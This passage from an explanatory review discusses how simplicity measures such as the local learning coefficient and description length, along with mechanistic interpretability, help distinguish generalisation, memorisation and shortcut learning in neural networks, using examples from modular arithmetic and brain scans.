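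The LLC at the end of training also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues derive a reference value of K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalising solution, where K is the number of hidden units and p is a prime. With p = 53, this is about 40,000 for 512 units and 81,000 for 1,024. Doubling the width doubles the score even if both networks add correctly, so scores from different architectures are not comparable.

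The evidence that the generalising solution is simpler comes from the estimates during training, not from the theoretical values. The formula for the memorising solution gives at most pK/2, or about 27,000 for 1,024 units, which is lower than the value for the generalising solution. But the two values are not comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the weights of the second.

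In singular learning theory, a lower LLC is also associated with a lower expected error on new data from the same source. This helps to distinguish a general rule from memorisation, but not from a shortcut, because the new data have the same bias as the training data.

### What the scores are good for

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the unintended cue and label the test examples by it, but most simplicity scores can be computed without either step. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from training data alone, and the estimate tracked a change that training accuracy did not reveal. Researchers can therefore use a score to decide where to look more closely.

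Scores can also show that two networks differ. If a measure depends only on a network's answers to a fixed list of inputs, two networks with different scores must answer at least one of those inputs differently, though networks with equal scores may also give different answers. A difference in a score computed from the parameters is weaker evidence, because the networks may have learned the same rule and only represent it differently.

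The strongest argument for these measures is that some can predict which rule training will favour. Marty and colleagues did this with description lengths, but they had to choose the cues and measure each one separately, so such predictions require a list of possible shortcuts.

Theory can also predict a preference without measuring complexity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which networks learn the unintended feature faster at the start of training if

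β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the unintended and intended signals, and α is the share of examples in which the unintended signal matches the label. If α is 0.95, the unintended signal needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the intended one to meet the condition. The paper calls this a "simplicity bias condition", but the condition compares the signals' strength and reliability, as Hermann and colleagues' measures of availability and predictivity do. So a correct prediction of what training favours is not always evidence about simplicity.

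### What mechanistic analysis adds

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Researchers can use it to identify the features a network computes, then change those features and observe whether the answers change. This can distinguish a feature the network uses from one it only encodes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution readers to consider carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network.

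The attention heads that helped Li and colleagues predict which bracket networks followed the nested rule did not always produce that behaviour. Researchers therefore need to change features, as well as find them, to test whether they cause a network's behaviour.

In photographs and medical scans, the unintended feature can be hard even to describe. A network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare three networks on the same test images: the one under examination, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. They divide the images into regions and rank them by their importance to each network. If the first network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's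 than the balanced network's ranking is, the first network may be using sex as a shortcut.

This method narrows down where a shortcut might be, but it requires data that include patients' sex, and Achara and colleagues describe its evidence as correlational. A network that detects Alzheimer's disease and one that predicts sex could both depend on the same part of the brain for different reasons.
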